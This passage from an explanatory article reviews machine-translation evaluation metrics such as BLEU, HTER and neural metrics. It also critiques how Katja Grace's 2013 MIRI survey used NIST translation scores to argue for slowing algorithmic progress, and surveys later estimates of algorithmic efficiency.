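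Most of the estimated adequacy gain comes from the correction for difficulty, which may be too large. The current system scored 52.3 BLEU points on the 2007 Czech test and 25.0 on the 2012 one. The drop could mean that the 2012 test was harder, or that the system had seen the 2007 texts and their translations in its training data. Even without the correction, average fluency and adequacy both rose, although adequacy fell for French and Spanish into English. Statistical translation therefore probably improved between 2007 and 2012, but the evidence for Arabic and Chinese is only indirect because the experiment did not cover them.

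DARPA's GALE programme, which supplied half of NIST's 2006 test, used HTER, a human measure better suited to checking BLEU gains. An editor corrects each machine translation, changing as little as possible, until it is fluent and has the right meaning. The score is the number of edits divided by the length of the corrected text, so lower is better. HTER largely avoids penalizing valid synonyms, since an editor would have no reason to change Linear B's "will not attend" to "would boycott". But editors differ in how they correct a text, and Graham and colleagues note that writing a new reference for every output is often too expensive.

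### BLEU and its successors

By 2021, some prominent researchers wanted to retire BLEU. *What do the metrics mean?* (2026) quotes Kocmi and colleagues' advice from that year, "Do not use BLEU", which they gave because they thought other metrics were better and researchers had overused it. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) supports them. In its tests, the neural metrics MetricX and COMET agreed with human judges much better than BLEU did. BLEU's agreement with the judges was close to random for translation from Spanish into Esperanto, though moderately good from Esperanto into Spanish.

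BLEU did better at WMT in 2025. It agreed with human raters on the better system in about 77 per cent of comparisons, averaged across 14 language pairs. The language model GPT-4.1, which judged translations without a reference, agreed with them in 85 per cent, but COMET and the latest MetricX managed only about 70 per cent. Optimizing translation systems for neural metrics explains some of this. Lavie and colleagues also point to harder texts, longer segments and a wider range of languages, but they could not fully explain why the older metrics did so well. BLEU's agreement with the raters was 0.15 lower in language pairs with poor reference translations than in pairs with excellent ones.

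Literary translation is a harder test for all of these metrics. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) compared eight models on the classic Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. BLEU's ranking of the models barely correlated with the human ranking (below 0.1), and newer metrics did only somewhat better. This is weak evidence about NIST's news tests, where the quality gaps between systems were larger and the language was plainer.

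Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, propose using metrics to reduce the amount of human rating needed. In their method, people rate a small sample of translations, a metric scores a much larger one, and the human ratings correct the metric's bias. Used alone, GEMBA, a recent metric based on a language model, gave 95 per cent confidence intervals that contained the true difference between two systems only about 30 per cent of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95 per cent of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone. BLEU also narrowed the intervals, though by much less than MetricX did.

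## How Katja Grace used the results as evidence on algorithmic progress

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a survey of how quickly algorithms improve. Grace wanted evidence about an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce still better systems. Grace (2013) reasoned that software minds could improve as fast as the algorithms behind them. If algorithms reliably became twice as good in six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. Jumps in progress also mattered, because a big enough jump could put one group far ahead of the rest.

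MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* defines algorithmic progress as better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware. Training data complicates this definition. A translation system trained on twice as much text may do better on the same computer, which the definition counts as algorithmic progress even if nobody has improved the method.

Translation plays a very small part in the survey, taking up three sentences and one of the fifty charts. The six domains are Boolean satisfiability (a class of logic puzzles), chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Translation falls under machine learning, along with speech transcription, parsing and computer vision.

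### The case for a slowdown

The chart is NIST's own comparison of progress-test scores for groups that took part in both 2008 and 2009. Grace comments only that most sites scored better in 2009. But in a discussion of how to measure progress, Grace writes that machine translation "appears to have slowed in terms of percentage accuracy", without giving figures. The summary goes further and describes "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy" in various forms of machine learning over recent decades.

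Grace also quotes Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, who thought that software for language and vision "tends to plateau out at a level considerably below human abilities". In an e-mail that Grace reprints, Davis described a common pattern. A trivial method does fairly well, some easy improvements follow, and then huge amounts of data and tuning raise performance a little more. After that, returns steadily diminish. As an example from translation, Davis cited a researcher whose system had scored about 0.37 on BLEU when the competition had 0.35. The gain did not impress Davis, but a colleague, Ralph Grishman, said that gaining two points was really hard.

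Davis was recalling a conversation from three or four years earlier and admitted not remembering the details. The example also compares two systems at one point in time, so it can't show whether progress was slowing. BBN gained about two points a year on the Arabic progress test, presumably with a lot of work, so gains that are "really hard" aren't necessarily rare.

Together, these passages suggest an argument that Grace never states in full: BLEU measures translation accuracy, accuracy has been rising more slowly, and so translation methods must be improving more slowly. None of these steps follows from the NIST chart.

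### BLEU is not a percentage of correct translations

BLEU combines the shares of an output's words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that match a reference, so a score of 0.37 does not mean that 37 per cent of the words or sentences are right. With no brevity penalty, an output would score 0.39 if 80 per cent of its words matched, along with 50 per cent of its word pairs, 30 per cent of its three-word sequences and 20 per cent of its four-word sequences. Grace's reading of the scores as accuracy was still natural, because NIST itself called BLEU "an accuracy metric" in its 2008 results.

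Grace cautioned that when progress slows on one measure, such as percentage accuracy, it always accelerates on some other. For instance, if accuracy goes from 80 to 90 to 95 per cent, the second gain is half the first, but each step halves the number of errors. A percentage point gained near 90 per cent also arguably adds more to the usefulness of translation software than one gained near 30 per cent.

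This argument is sound for a true percentage but hard to apply to BLEU, which has no known score for a perfect translation. The translations of Galen that human raters considered nearly perfect scored below 0.2. BBN's Arabic gain on the progress test between 2008 and 2012 closed 13 per cent of the remaining gap if a perfect translation of those texts would score 1, but 42 per cent if it would score only 0.6.

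### One interval cannot show a slowdown

Seeing a slowdown takes at least three rounds of scores, because a slowdown is a change in the rate of progress, but Grace's chart has only two. NIST published the third round's scores on 28 August 2012, more than a year before the final version of Grace's survey, but the survey does not use them.

The 2012 scores would have given Grace's claim some support, but only for Chinese. Gains on the Chinese progress test slowed after 2009, while BBN's Arabic gains did not. The groups that joined in 2009 add to this contrast. Five groups have Arabic scores for both 2009 and 2012, and all five improved, with a median gain of 5.7 points. The median gain for the five Chinese entries was 1.7 points. All ten entries cover the same 34 months, so a general slowdown in translation methods does not explain the weak Chinese results well.

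Four years of scores can't support a claim about "recent decades", which rests more on the survey's evidence about other tasks. The parsing accuracies that Grace lists rose from 60–77 per cent in 1989 to 90 per cent in 1992, but only to 93.2 per cent by 2008. These are real percentages and they flatten out, though Grace passes on a warning that the later ones are not directly comparable.

### Methods, data and hardware

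Even a clear slowdown in score gains would not show that methods were improving more slowly, because scores also depend on training data. Google entered both the constrained and the unconstrained track in 2008, and its results give a rough idea of how much scores depend on that data.

| Google's 2008 entries | Constrained | Unconstrained | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic to English | 0.4557 | 0.4772 | +2.2 |
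| Chinese to English | 0.2999 | 0.3195 | +2.0 |
| English to Chinese | 0.4142 | 0.4710 | +5.7 |

IBM's Arabic score was also 2.1 points higher in the unconstrained track. Both tracks used the same texts and scoring, and each company probably used similar methods in both. For translation into English, extra data therefore raised scores by about as much as a year of BBN's progress in Arabic.

Other experiments varied the amount of data directly. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, found that each doubling of the news text used to train Google's language model added about 0.5 BLEU points, while each doubling of general web text added about 0.15. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) describes the same pattern for statistical systems in general, with each doubling of the data, whether parallel or in one language, giving a fixed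 increase in BLEU.

If these rates held for BBN, its 2.4-point gain in Chinese between 2008 and 2012 could in principle be explained by about five doublings of the news text for its language model, or roughly 27 times as much text. The 7.7-point gain in Arabic would take more than 15 doublings, or about 40,000 times as much text, so something else must account for most of it. Better methods are the obvious candidate, but more parallel text may also have contributed, as it did for Edinburgh in 2005.

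The amount of parallel text permitted in the constrained track could grow over the years. The Linguistic Data Consortium kept releasing new Chinese-English collections, including at least eight with catalogue numbers from 2007 to 2010.

A fixed gain per doubling of data also means that scores can flatten while methods keep improving at the same pace. A group that doubles its data every year will see its gains shrink when it runs out of new text. Davis's description of researchers using huge bodies of parallel text and then "tuning like crazy" fits this explanation as well as it fits a shortage of new ideas.

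Using more data also takes more hardware. *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (Franz and Brants, 2006) described how Google used its data centres to expand its training text from at most a few billion words to about a trillion. This was far more text than Edinburgh's machines could handle. NIST's results do not record what hardware each group used.

Better software can make up for limited hardware. In 2013 researchers trained a language model on 126 billion words in under three days on a single machine. On a smaller model, their program used 7.7 per cent of the memory that a standard program needed. If such a program raised BLEU scores, the gain could be attributed to a better algorithm, a larger training set or a cheaper computer.

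Researchers can isolate a method's effect by changing one component of a system and leaving the rest alone. Schwenk and Koehn (2008) did this with a neural language model, which represents words as points in a continuous space and so can generalize to word sequences absent from its training data. They used it to reorder the candidate translations of a strong statistical system and gained over two BLEU points. Methods clearly could produce gains as large as those from extra data. But NIST's entrants changed methods, data and hardware together between rounds, so their scores don't show how much each contributed.

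### Where the headline figure comes from

Grace's survey is best known for finding that algorithmic progress has contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware progress. Grace supports this with evidence from chess and Go programs, physics simulations, satisfiability solvers and mixed integer programming (a kind of optimization used for planning and scheduling), and the finding does not depend on the translation scores.

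In several of these domains, the effects of software and hardware are much easier to separate. The satisfiability competition ran every solver on the same machines. Software companies ran old and new versions of their optimization programs on modern computers, and found that some had roughly doubled in speed each year. For chess, Grace could subtract the estimated effect of faster hardware from the total rise in program ratings. The estimates were noisy, but they suggested that hardware accounted for about half of the progress. The survey has no such calculation for translation or any other kind of machine learning.

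The distinction is easy to lose when others repeat the figure. *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), from AI Impacts, a research project that Grace helped to found, gives it as an estimate for "overall performance progress" and lists machine learning among the areas measured. But AI Impacts attaches "low confidence" to the figure, says that it had not recently examined the subject carefully, and notes that machine learning had sped up since 2013.

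Grace was also modest about the survey, calling it "a collection of first glances" at areas where improvement is easy to measure. Grace warned that easily measured qualities may improve faster than others, especially when the measures guide the work, so they may overstate the progress people care about. This applies to NIST's scores because most groups were tuning their systems on BLEU. But Grace trusted competitions more than success stories picked out afterwards, and the progress test does well by that standard, since NIST chose the texts before anyone knew who would improve.

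### What happened to the plateau

Davis wrote that "in the current state of things" researchers could only keep working on data and tuning. Within a few years, neural translation had changed that. It replaces the separate translation and language models with a single network. One part encodes the source sentence as lists of numbers, and another produces the English word by word, giving the most weight at each step to the most relevant source words.

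In *Upping the Ante*, Hadiwinoto and Ng (2018) tested such a system on NIST's old Chinese tests. The table compares the scores of their best single network and their full system of four combined networks with the best constrained scores from the original evaluations.

| Chinese test | Best constrained score at the time | Single network, 2018 | Full system, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.3531 | 0.4340 | 0.4778 |
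| 2006 | 0.3393 | 0.4343 | 0.4937 |
| 2008 | 0.3089 | 0.3678 | 0.4148 |

The comparison favors the neural system because Hadiwinoto and Ng ignored capitalization, which usually raises BLEU by a point or two, and their training data included collections published as late as 2014. But capitalization can't explain even the single network's lead of between 5.9 and 9.5 points. They also compared the full system with the best results in 403 papers published between 2007 and 2017. This time they matched the treatment of capitals and the brevity penalty, though the papers' training data still varied. The full system beat all but one of them, and lost to that one by less than 0.1 points on a single part of one test.

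Some of the neural gain came from extra computation. Combining four networks added 4.4 points on average over the best single one, but required training and running all four. How much a body of text helps depends on the method that uses it. Statistical systems had relied heavily on conventional language models, but reordering the neural output with one trained on 3.8 billion words of English added just 0.11 points.

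The full system's lead on the 2008 test is 10.6 points after ten years, or roughly one point a year. Between 2008 and 2012, the best listed Chinese score on the progress test rose by about 0.8 points a year. Translation from Chinese therefore kept improving at about its earlier pace over the decade, though two endpoints can't show whether the improvement was steady.

Early neural systems did far worse than statistical ones on subjects outside their training text, a weakness that a news test could miss. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* gives the example of a German sentence meaning "Look around you". A neural system trained on film subtitles translated it correctly, but one trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", which is fluent but wrong. Grace had similarly noted that a speech recognition system's accuracy in one setting is easier to measure than the range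 of settings in which it works.

In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that raters scored their system's sentences no lower than those of professional translators. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk replied the same year in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They showed professional translators whole articles instead of single sentences, and the translators preferred the human versions. Researchers were by then disputing whether machines had already matched professionals on news, which suggests that progress had not stopped at a plateau "considerably below human abilities".

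General-purpose language models have since produced good translations of much more than news, including near-perfect ones of Galen, though quality still varies with the language and the kind of text. Davis may well have been right about diminishing returns from tuning statistical systems, but was wrong to expect them across the field, even while allowing for exceptions and startling improvements.

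### Later measures of algorithmic progress

Later researchers measured progress by fixing a level of performance and comparing how much computation methods from different years needed to reach it, which avoided having to interpret the size of a BLEU gain. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI found that training a network to recognize images as well as a leading 2012 system took 44 times less computation by 2019. In English-to-French translation, they found that a 2017 system needed 61 times less computation than a 2014 one to reach the same BLEU score. Because this method uses BLEU only to set the level of performance, it doesn't matter that BLEU is not a percentage, but the result still depends on equal scores meaning roughly equal quality.

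This is much closer to MIRI's definition of algorithmic progress than anything in the NIST results. It also suggests that translation methods improved very quickly soon after Grace's survey, at least during the switch to neural systems.

Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, extended the approach to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, but found that growth in computation had contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms had. This comparison differs from the one behind Grace's headline figure, because much of the growth in computation came from developers spending more money, whereas Grace compared algorithms with improvements in hardware.

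Newer work questions whether the contributions of hardware and software can be cleanly separated. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their small-scale experiments and a survey of other work could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, so switching to it improves efficiency much more in a large data centre than on a small computer. Grace had proposed estimating software progress by subtracting hardware's contribution from the total, but for algorithms like the transformer, the result depends on how much hardware one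 assumes.
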